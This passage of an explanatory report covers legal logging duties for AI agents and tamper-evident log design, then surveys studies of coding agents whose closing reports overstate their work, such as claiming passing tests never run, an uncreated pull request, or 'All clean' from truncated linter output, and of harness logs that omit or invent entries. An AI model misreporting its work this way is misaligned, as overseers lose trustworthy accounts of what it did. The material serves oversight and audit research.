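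The problem is smaller when one company makes both the model and the agent, because that company is then the provider of the whole system and controls the classifier logs. With some exceptions, the AI Office has sole authority over such systems. It can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. An agent bought directly from a platform's owner may therefore come with stronger legal duties on platform records than one bought from an independent software company.

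### The dates

The Digital Omnibus delayed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

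A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether a hiring agent launched in November 2027 stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Its provider has an incentive to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly, but that will be hard to argue if it swaps in a new model every few months.

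Products under Annex I may have different logging rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit particular duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 21. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, including a counterpart to the provider's duty to keep logs, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

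### Two unfinished standards

Since Article 12 names so few records, technical standards will likely supply much of the practical detail. Once the Commission has published a European standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who thinks the system falls short has to show why.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are developing a draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1. Its title, *AI trustworthiness framework — Part 1: Logging, transparency and human oversight*, indicates that it covers Articles 12 to 14. The standard was still unfinished in September 2026, so providers could not yet rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

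ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is closer to completion. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as an FDIS, a final draft on which national standards bodies vote before publication. It too was unfinished in September. According to the public abstract, the standard will provide common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. An information model normally defines the kinds of entry, their fields and how they relate, which is the detail that Article 12 lacks. The abstract does not name the fields, so it is unclear whether they include a tool call's arguments or a change of model. The standard would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if a European standards body adopted it and the Commission published its reference.

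### The Product Liability Directive

Lawsuits may give companies a stronger reason to keep logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, almost a year before the first high-risk logging duties begin, and applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

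Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is several gigabytes of agent logs. The defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way.

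Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it with presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use

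One of the directive's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, applies the second presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. If a provider ignored Article 12 and was sued, the court might therefore presume that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

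The directive does not require anyone to create a log. A defendant that never recorded its classifier runs has nothing to disclose about them, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat that as a failure to disclose. But the directive does make a good log more valuable to its owner, because a company can use records showing that the agent behaved properly to rebut a presumption. Without them, it may have to rely on experts' guesses.

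The directive's scope is also narrow. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. A family could sue if an agent deleted their photographs, but the accounting firm's client could not use the directive over a leaked invoice. The firm could not use it to make a platform disclose its records either. An injured consumer might be able to, because the directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable and a court might regard the platform's model as a component.

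### Older rules for particular sectors

Record-keeping rules that predate AI agents can also apply to them. These rules cover an activity or a type of record, so they still apply when a company has software do the work.

In the United States, Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as the production records of drugs and medical devices. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy statute, covers electronic health information held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that process it for them. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how broker-dealers must preserve their records, most of which are listed in Rule 17a-3. In the EU, the MiFID II directive and the regulations under it govern firms that do high-frequency algorithmic trading. UN Regulation 157 covers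 cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver's control. These lane-keeping systems act on their own, although they aren't agents in the sense of models that call tools, and their designers had to decide what an investigator would need after a crash.

| Rule | What the record contains | How the rule protects it | How others obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | events relevant to risk and monitoring | no specific method | provider gives authorities access to logs it controls |
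| 21 CFR Part 11 | date and time of each entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record | secure, computer-generated audit trail; changes may not hide earlier values | accurate and complete copies, readable by people and machines, for the FDA |
| HIPAA Security Rule | activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information | choice of method left to the organisation | health department may inspect relevant records |
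| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | terms and times of each order; business communications; accounts | storage that nobody can overwrite, or an audit trail of every change | prompt, complete copies for the SEC |
| EU high-frequency trading | every order, cancellation, execution and quote, in time order | no alteration except corrections that leave the original visible | to the financial regulator on request |
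| UN Regulation 157 | each activation, deactivation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre and detected collision, with time and software version | protection against tampering; data must survive a crash | through a standard electronic interface, subject to national law |

The trading rules come closest to the fields in the accounting firm's example entry. Under Rule 17a-3, the record of a customer's order includes its terms, the account, the time of entry and the price at execution. If an agent placed the order, these would correspond to the arguments and result of a tool call. The EU's rules on transaction reports, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, go further on attribution by requiring the report to identify any algorithm that made the investment decision, using an identifier unique to that set of code or strategy. High-frequency firms keep their order records for five years. Firms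 that trade by algorithm must also record each material change to their trading software, including when it was made, what changed, who made it and who approved it.

UN Regulation 157 likewise requires that an investigator be able to identify the software version in the car at the time of each recorded event. A similar rule for the hiring agent would show which model ranked the applicant, a question the AI Act leaves open. The car's record is otherwise sparse. It shows that the system asked the driver to take over, and why, but it doesn't have to include what the cameras captured.

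Part 11 has precise rules for logging changes to records but does not require reads to be logged. If an agent at a drug company corrects a temperature in a production record, the audit trail must show when, and the old figure must remain readable. Under a rule of this kind, the log would not have to show that the agent in the accounting firm's faulty run read the payroll file without being asked.

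HIPAA's Security Rule requires audit controls for activity in general, which includes reading, but it names no fields, format or method of protection for the log. It is about as unspecific as Article 12 of the AI Act on what the log must contain. It does require organisations to review their activity records regularly. It is stronger than the AI Act in one respect, because it also binds companies that handle health information on a hospital's behalf. A platform that processes patient records for a hospital's agent therefore has to record activity in its own systems, but the rule does not clearly oblige it to show those activity records to the hospital.

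Rule 17a-4 deals most directly with records held by a third party. A broker-dealer may let an outside company keep its required records, but that company must give the SEC a written undertaking. In its traditional form, the undertaking states that the records belong to the broker-dealer and that the company will surrender them promptly on request. The broker-dealer remains responsible for the records. Under the AI Act's logging articles, by contrast, a provider's or deployer's duty covers only logs under its control. A similar undertaking from AI platforms would remove much of the uncertainty about classifier logs, at least for records that the law already required someone to keep.

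The SEC no longer prescribes a single technology for protecting records. For decades, Rule 17a-4 required storage that cannot be overwritten or erased. Since amendments in 2022, a firm may instead keep an audit trail that records every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, so that the original can be recreated. The electronic system must be able to export both the record and its audit trail.

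All of these rules except HIPAA's are more specific than Article 12's general requirement because they cover narrower subjects. A regulator can list the parts of a share order, but Article 12 has to cover hiring agents, exam graders and border control systems. The only part of the AI Act's logging rules that is similarly specific is the minimum list for biometric identification. Because the sector rules are narrow, they also miss much of what an agent does. A broker-dealer's records would show that an agent sold some shares, but not necessarily which document led it to sell them. It is also unsettled whether an employee's exchange with an agent counts as a business communication, which the firm would have to preserve.

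### Does any US AI law require operation logs?

No U.S. federal AI statute requires companies to log what their agents do, nor do the best-known state AI acts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI and lets the attorney general demand information about a system, including its purpose and how the company monitors it. Colorado's AI act of 2024, as first passed, required companies to assess high-risk systems and keep the assessments. These assessments describe a system in general rather than what it did on a particular day.

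California's employment regulations come closest to imposing a logging duty. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, which includes the data that goes into such a system and the results that come out. An employer that uses an agent to rank applicants must therefore keep the CVs and the rankings. The regulations do not require the employer to log the agent's tool calls or to obtain a record of which model the platform used.

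## How can a log show that it has not been altered?

The EU's AI Act names no method of protecting a log against alteration, so providers and operators have to choose one. Most designers of logging systems for agents use the same few cryptographic tools, which long predate agents. These tools let someone who checks a log detect changes, but they don't prevent them. How much that person can detect depends mainly on whether they hold something that the log's writer cannot change.

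### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, which the agent systems described below use, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Even reordering an entry's fields changes its hash, so a log needs one fixed way of writing its entries.

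A digital signature shows who signed an entry. The signer creates it with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. If the accounting firm signs its log entries, an intruder without the private key can't replace one unnoticed, but the firm can, because it can sign the new version. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs the records of agent runs, and acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that passes every later check.

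### A hash chain by hand

In this example, the firm's agent emails four clients their totals, and the log stores each amount. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so we use a toy fingerprint. For each entry, we add the previous entry's fingerprint to the amount, square the sum and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so we add 0.

| Entry | Amount (euros) | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
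|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 0 | 312² = 97,344 | 344 |
| 2 | 127 | 344 | 471² = 221,841 | 841 |
| 3 | 483 | 841 | 1,324² = 1,752,976 | 976 |
| 4 | 268 | 976 | 1,244² = 1,547,536 | 536 |

Later, someone at the firm changes the amount in entry 2 from 127 to 172 to hide a mistake. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 344 + 172 = 516, and 516² = 266,256, so the fingerprint should be 256. The log has 841, so verification fails at entry 2. If the person also replaces entry 2's fingerprint with 256, entry 2 passes, but verification fails at entry 3, which still lists 841 as its previous fingerprint.

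*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, uses this kind of chain. Each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The checking program starts at the first row and reports the first break it finds, and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or a row that doesn't match its own hash.

The toy function is unsafe for a real log because someone can alter an entry without changing its fingerprint. Changing 127 to 685 gives 1,029² = 1,058,841, which also ends in 841, so every later fingerprint stays the same and the auditor finds nothing. Nobody knows how to find a replacement entry with the same fingerprint under SHA-256.

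### What the writer can still do

Even with a perfect hash function, the person at the firm can change an entry and then recompute the fingerprints so that every link matches. With 172 in entry 2, the four fingerprints become 344, 256, 121 and 321, and the whole chain passes the check. A computer can do this quickly even for a very long log. The person could also delete entry 4 without changing anything else, since the three remaining entries still form a valid chain.

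*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test that confirms the problem with deletion. Its checker detected a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not the removal of entries from the end of the chain, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) offers a partial solution for a machine that can be trusted until an attacker takes it over. The machine starts with a secret key that a separate, trusted computer also holds. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker finds only the current key and can't derive the keys that protect earlier entries from it, but the trusted computer can still derive all of them. The method protects only entries made before the takeover. It also offers little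 protection against a firm that plans from the start to rewrite its own log, because the firm could keep a copy of the first key.

A checkpoint also reveals changes made by the firm itself. Suppose an outside auditor noted "four entries, final fingerprint 536" on the day of the emails. The rewritten chain ends in 321 and the shortened one has only three entries, so neither matches the auditor's note. The auditor would know that the log had changed but not where, and would need earlier checkpoints or an old copy to trace the change to entry 2.

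Checkpoints have two practical weaknesses. Anyone relying on a checkpoint has to get it from the party that holds it, because the firm could supply a new checkpoint to match an altered log. The firm can also rewrite anything it has added since the last checkpoint, so with hourly checkpoints it has up to an hour to remove an embarrassing entry.

### Merkle trees

An auditor who wants to check one entry of a hash chain against a checkpoint has to process every later entry up to that checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this takes about 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. The paper's prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

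A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For the firm's four entries, with H standing for the hash function, it looks like this:

```
             root = H(ab, cd)
            /                \
     ab = H(a, b)        cd = H(c, d)
      /      \            /      \
     a        b          c        d
  entry 1  entry 2    entry 3  entry 4
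```

The root serves as the checkpoint, and a change to any entry changes every hash above it. Suppose the third client wants to confirm that the log contains the email to her. She has entry 3 and has obtained the root from the auditor. The firm sends her an inclusion proof, which here consists of the two hashes d and ab. She then takes three steps:

1. She hashes entry 3 to get c.
2. She hashes c with d to get cd.
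3. She hashes ab with cd and compares the result with the root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the auditor recorded the root. To produce a proof for a made-up entry, the firm would have to find hashes that combine to give the same root, and nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

An inclusion proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, because a tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof.

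A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with all the entries of an older one. Suppose the auditor has one root from when the log had three entries, H(ab, c), and another from when it had four, H(ab, H(c, d)). The firm sends ab, c and d. The auditor uses ab and c to rebuild the old root, and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the firm had altered entry 2 after the first root was made, ab would have changed, so no single value of ab would fit both roots. The proof saves little work with four entries, but in a log of a million it is about as short as an inclusion proof.

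Crosby and Wallach designed these checks for a writer that nobody trusts, but they assume that at least one auditor is honest and that some auditor examines every checkpoint. The writer can alter an entry without risk if it knows that nobody will audit it. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) proposed the same two kinds of proof for website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. A certificate company might issue a false certificate by mistake or after a break-in. Public logs let site owners look for certificates they never requested. The specification became RFC 6962 in 2013, and several designers of agent logs have since copied its tree structure.

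### Showing different logs to different readers

The firm might keep two logs of the same run, one that includes the unrequested read of payroll data and one that omits it, and show its client the second. Each log has valid hashes and signatures and passes its own consistency proofs, so a reader who sees only one of them can't detect the deception.

The client and the auditor can check whether the firm has shown them different logs by comparing their checkpoints. Two checkpoints for the same number of entries must have the same root. If the numbers of entries differ, the client and the auditor can ask the firm for a consistency proof from the shorter log to the longer one, which it can't produce if the logs have diverged. If the firm signed two conflicting checkpoints, the client and the auditor can show both to anyone else as evidence.

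Readers have to compare checkpoints to find out whether the firm has shown them different versions of the log. Crosby and Wallach require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint on to auditors immediately. Alternatively, the writer can publish a single checkpoint where everyone can see it. Certificate Transparency called for its users to exchange checkpoints but left the mechanism for later. Seyedkazemi Ardebili instead uses witnesses, independent parties who each sign a checkpoint before readers accept it. To show two versions, the firm would need the witnesses' signatures on both, and an honest witness wouldn't sign conflicting checkpoints.

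### "Right to History"

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. The accompanying software, PunkGo, has a central program called the kernel, which checks the actions that agents submit and adds them to a Merkle tree. Zhang states five properties that the kernel should always have:

- Append-only: no agent can change or delete an earlier entry.
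- Completeness: every action that passes the permission and budget checks gets an entry.
- Integrity: the root always matches the log's contents.
- Boundary enforcement: an agent can't have an action accepted outside its permitted targets.
- Energy conservation: no agent can exceed its budget of "energy", a limit on how much it may do.

The tests of these properties were small. To test the append-only property, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the entry no longer matched the original root. To test completeness, Zhang ran 20 actions, and the kernel recorded all 15 that were permitted and refused the other five. A separate program confirmed ten inclusion proofs and a consistency proof from ten entries to fifteen. The kernel gave the right answer in seven permission scenarios, and it refused a seventh action when an agent had energy for only six. These results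 show that the software works as designed in ordinary cases. The accompanying proofs are sketches that no computer has checked, and no independent party tried to break the system.

Completeness also has a narrow meaning here. The agent carries out an action and then reports it to the kernel, which checks the report's format but not whether it is true. An action that never reaches the kernel leaves no entry. Refused actions leave none either, so an auditor couldn't tell, for example, that an agent had tried to alter a forbidden file five times. Zhang treats omitting refusals as a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging them as an option.

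Zhang assumes that the kernel and the hardware are trustworthy, and excludes attackers with full administrator access, who could stop the kernel, edit the database and build a new tree. This is a serious limit for software meant for personal computers, where the owner usually has that access. The log can protect owners from their agents, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the owner and someone else. The kernel can export signed checkpoints, which would help if an outside party held them, but Zhang has not yet built that part.

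### "Agent Flight Recorder"

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, did build outside checkpoints. Their recorder chains the entries, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree and puts a hash derived from each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They tested how much each layer contributes by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions:

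| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten because the last entry has no successor that contains its hash. With the trees, the checker could detect a change there by comparing the last entry with the hash stored when its group closed. An attacker who could also replace the stored hashes would presumably escape that check, so the 100% detection rate depends on keeping those hashes out of attackers' reach. The percentages come from a single run for each kind of tampering, so they show how the design behaves but don't measure how often it would catch real attackers.

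Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the checkpoints' computation on a test network and used assumed prices to estimate their cost. A checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, this would leave the latest 100 seconds of the log open to rewriting. A checkpoint every ten events would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

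The case for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the parties have agreed, a timestamping service or an ordinary public log may be cheaper and simpler. The accounting firm and its client could name an auditor in their contract, so a blockchain would add little for them. The blockchain also holds only hashes, so no one can recover the events if the firm loses every copy.

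Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder can't see an action that bypasses it. Like Schneier and Kelsey, they accept that a machine may write false entries after an attacker captures it. If the attacker deletes entries from the end of the log, recovering those entries requires a copy on another machine.

### What it costs

Published delays for agent systems range from less than 0.1 milliseconds to more than 8 milliseconds per action, but the measurements cover different work.

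| Source | Median or average time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 ms | formatting, hashing and grouping one event |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 0.174 ms | all checks on a request with one tool call, mostly of signatures |
| Zhang | 0.67 to 1.27 ms | permission and budget checks, storage and tree update |
| Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms | a network round trip, risk classification and policy check |

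Bindschaedler and colleagues found that logging without protection took 0.020 ms per event and that their full system added about 0.028 ms. It also raised storage from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 ms or longer because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event. The researchers suggest preparing these transactions in the background. In five recordings of a real coding agent, with only 38 events in total, the protection added about 0.014 ms per event.

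Zhang's figures come from 200 timed repetitions of each kind of action on one desktop computer, which handled about 400 actions a second. The proofs were small, at 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, but producing one took 19 ms because the program loaded every stored hash first. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical for the same reason. A better implementation could remove this fault.

Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a checkpoint between the model and its tools. It signs and chains its records, but it also decides whether each call may run, so its reported time per call is mostly irrelevant to how much time tamper-evidence adds. The median was 8.3 ms over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the slowest 1% took at least 23.1 ms. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues do not report an attempt to alter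 its log.

Even a delay of 8.3 ms is less than 1% of a model call that takes one second, so it is not a good reason for the accounting firm to leave a log unprotected. The firm will probably have more trouble finding an independent party to hold the checkpoints and someone to check them.

### Which attacks each method detects

The table assumes that the writer holds the signing key and that the auditor gets the checkpoint from an independent party. A Merkle tree and a chain detect the same attacks when each has a checkpoint, but the tree's proofs are much shorter. None of these methods detects that an entry was never written or was false when written, as the firm's faulty log showed.

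| Attack | Hash chain | Signed hash chain | Chain or tree with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit of one entry, with later hashes left alone | Yes, except sometimes in the last entry | Yes, unless the writer re-signs the last entry | Yes |
| Deletion from the middle, with later hashes left alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truncation (cutting off the end) | No | No | Yes, for entries the checkpoint covers |
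| Full rewrite | No | Only if an outsider without the key did it | Yes, for entries the checkpoint covers |
| Different logs for different readers | No | Only if readers compare signed logs | Yes, if readers compare checkpoints or use the same one |
| Entry never written | No | No | No |

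## Why can an unaltered log still be incomplete or false?

A hash chain protects whatever a program wrote, even if entries are false or missing. Someone who was not present for a run usually has two accounts of it, the agent's closing message and the harness's log, and researchers have tested both.

### What the agent's own report leaves out

The employee at the accounting firm reads only the closing message, which is the agent's own account of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work such messages cover. They used a public collection of sessions in which developers had coding agents work on their projects, and studied the 5,115 that had both a closing report and a log of tool calls. They split each report into claims, such as "updated the config file", and matched each claim to an action in the log.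 On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

The 9.4% measures how much agents compress their reports, not how often they conceal something. A report that listed every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. If an agent edits a file ten times and reports "updated the file", the method counts nine of the edits as omitted, although most readers would not miss them. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

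The missing steps still matter to an auditor. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action in the session, its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For example, a message that the agent has emailed the total doesn't show whether the agent opened the payroll file.

Some reports also contain false claims. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, but its log contains no command that would create one. It is unclear how common this is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim. On a sample of 99 claims, the model agreed with a human annotator only 56% of the time and too often judged claims to be supported, so the researchers draw no conclusion from its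 estimate that 35% of claims lacked support.

Other measurements suggest that the rate depends on the agent. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code did in two, while most configurations never did. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their closing message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved, so an agent can run the tests and still overstate the result.

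A false claim often starts from a real action. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, and cut its output down to one line. That line showed only that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but the agent reported "All clean." A reader who saw the line next to the claim could have noticed that it didn't support the claim. Reports of success need the most careful checking. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with it.

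An agent's plan may be another source of error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. They don't know why, and they don't treat the pattern as evidence of intent.

### What the harness's log leaves out

The harness's log is better evidence than the closing message because software, not the model, writes it during the run. But the harness can also be wrong, and usually no other program keeps a record to compare with its log. Dai and colleagues found no such independent record in any of the sixteen open-source frameworks they examined, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only audit logs, and the other thirteen had none. In a finer comparison of session records, fourteen frameworks either kept no lasting record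 or rewrote or deleted theirs in normal operation.

A language model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the other. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out Claude Code because its source code is not public. The result is credible for open-source coding tools but provides little evidence about commercial services.

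Commercial monitoring products don't necessarily record what a log leaves out. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), products such as LangSmith and Phoenix focus on what the instrumented application reports about itself, so a call that the harness omits from its own log may be missing from the dashboard too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Ring-0 by Default* that agents can often write to their own transcripts.

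Dai and colleagues showed that a log with a valid hash chain can still be false. They modified aider, a coding harness, to write a false log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model had never made, that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs also lose content when nobody is trying to falsify them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a reply contains more, the harness rejects it, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in 19 of 28 runs the saved log lacked tool calls the model had made. The logs omitted 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%). Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls,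 14 contained an argument the harness rejects, and two remain unexplained.

These gaps hide attempted calls but no file changes, because the refused calls never ran. If the accounting firm's agent had asked for the payroll file and two others in one reply, a harness like this would have refused the calls, and the firm would never learn that the agent had tried to open the payroll file.

The gaps also depended on the model. The researchers' checks found misleading SWE-agent logs in 15 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 (the checks missed four of the 19 because of their thresholds), 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and four of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. An operator that tested its log with one model could therefore lose entries after switching to another. Of 365 unaltered logs from the study's five harnesses, 33 (9%) would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

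### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader could make up for not having a second record. Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, for at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks used small projects with invented data to recreate failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5. Three models then read the logs, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code.

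With the log, the models named the fault that the agent had worked on in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. A log is therefore useful for diagnosis even if nobody can verify it.

Detecting alterations was much harder. The researchers took 115 logs and changed one item in a copy of each by removing a message, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until a model shown the original and the copy side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Each reader then judged single logs without seeing the other version. Twenty human volunteers did the same, with three judging each log.

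| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the false logs, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine ones. Sonnet flagged only 5% of the genuine logs, but even that rate would be a problem in practice. Suppose one log in 100 is false and an auditor has Sonnet read 10,000 of them. At these rates, it would flag about 49 of the 100 false logs and about 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

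Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing in the remaining text looks strange. The researchers asked Sonnet whether each of aider's logs was faithful. It flagged seven of the fourteen logs with a missing reply, but also five of thirteen faithful ones. It flagged the invented statement about passing tests in all fourteen logs that contained it. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted that statement as the agent's own report all fourteen times. A model that summarises logs may therefore repeat a false entry that it would have flagged if asked whether the log was faithful.

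The models also overstated how well their answers were supported. Each had to quote the passages behind its answer and label whether they rested on anything other than the agent's own words. Sonnet labeled 87% of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical rule found it for only 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An auditor who asks a model how well supported its findings are should expect an overconfident answer.

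### How a second writer works

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same operations. The researchers call this second record the ledger, and the method has five steps:

1. A program between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. Another program records each process that starts in the sandbox, how it ended, and each file that changes.
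3. Both programs write to the ledger, which the harness cannot edit. A hash chain links its rows, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, a script divides the harness's log into units, each consisting of one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool result.
5. The script compares the log with the ledger in both directions. Anything that only the ledger contains is an omission. Anything that only the log contains is an invention or a rewrite.

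This comparison in both directions is called reconciliation. Suppose that the accounting firm had a ledger for its faulty run, and that the harness had also added a sentence the model never wrote:

| Item | In the ledger | In the harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call to read the March invoice file | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Tool call to read the payroll file | Yes | No | Omission |
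| Tool call to email the total, with the result "sent" | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Message that the client has confirmed receipt | No | Yes | Invention |

The email's records match even though the client never received it, because the tool returned "sent" and both records contain that result. Reconciliation shows whether the log agrees with the messages that passed between the programs, but those messages can be false.

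The script needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format, and a list of exceptions for text that a harness has good reason to log without sending to the model. The last tool result of a run is a common exception, because the run ends before the harness would send it back. The rest of the mechanism is about 230 lines of code and added about one millisecond to each model call. The stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The minimum would be 1.08 times as much.

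### What reconciliation found

The researchers ran four tests. The last two are better evidence because, in the first two, the researchers already knew the logs or had used them to write the rules.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's deliberately false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, on which they wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | not measurable, because the script could use the originals |
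| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions chosen beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

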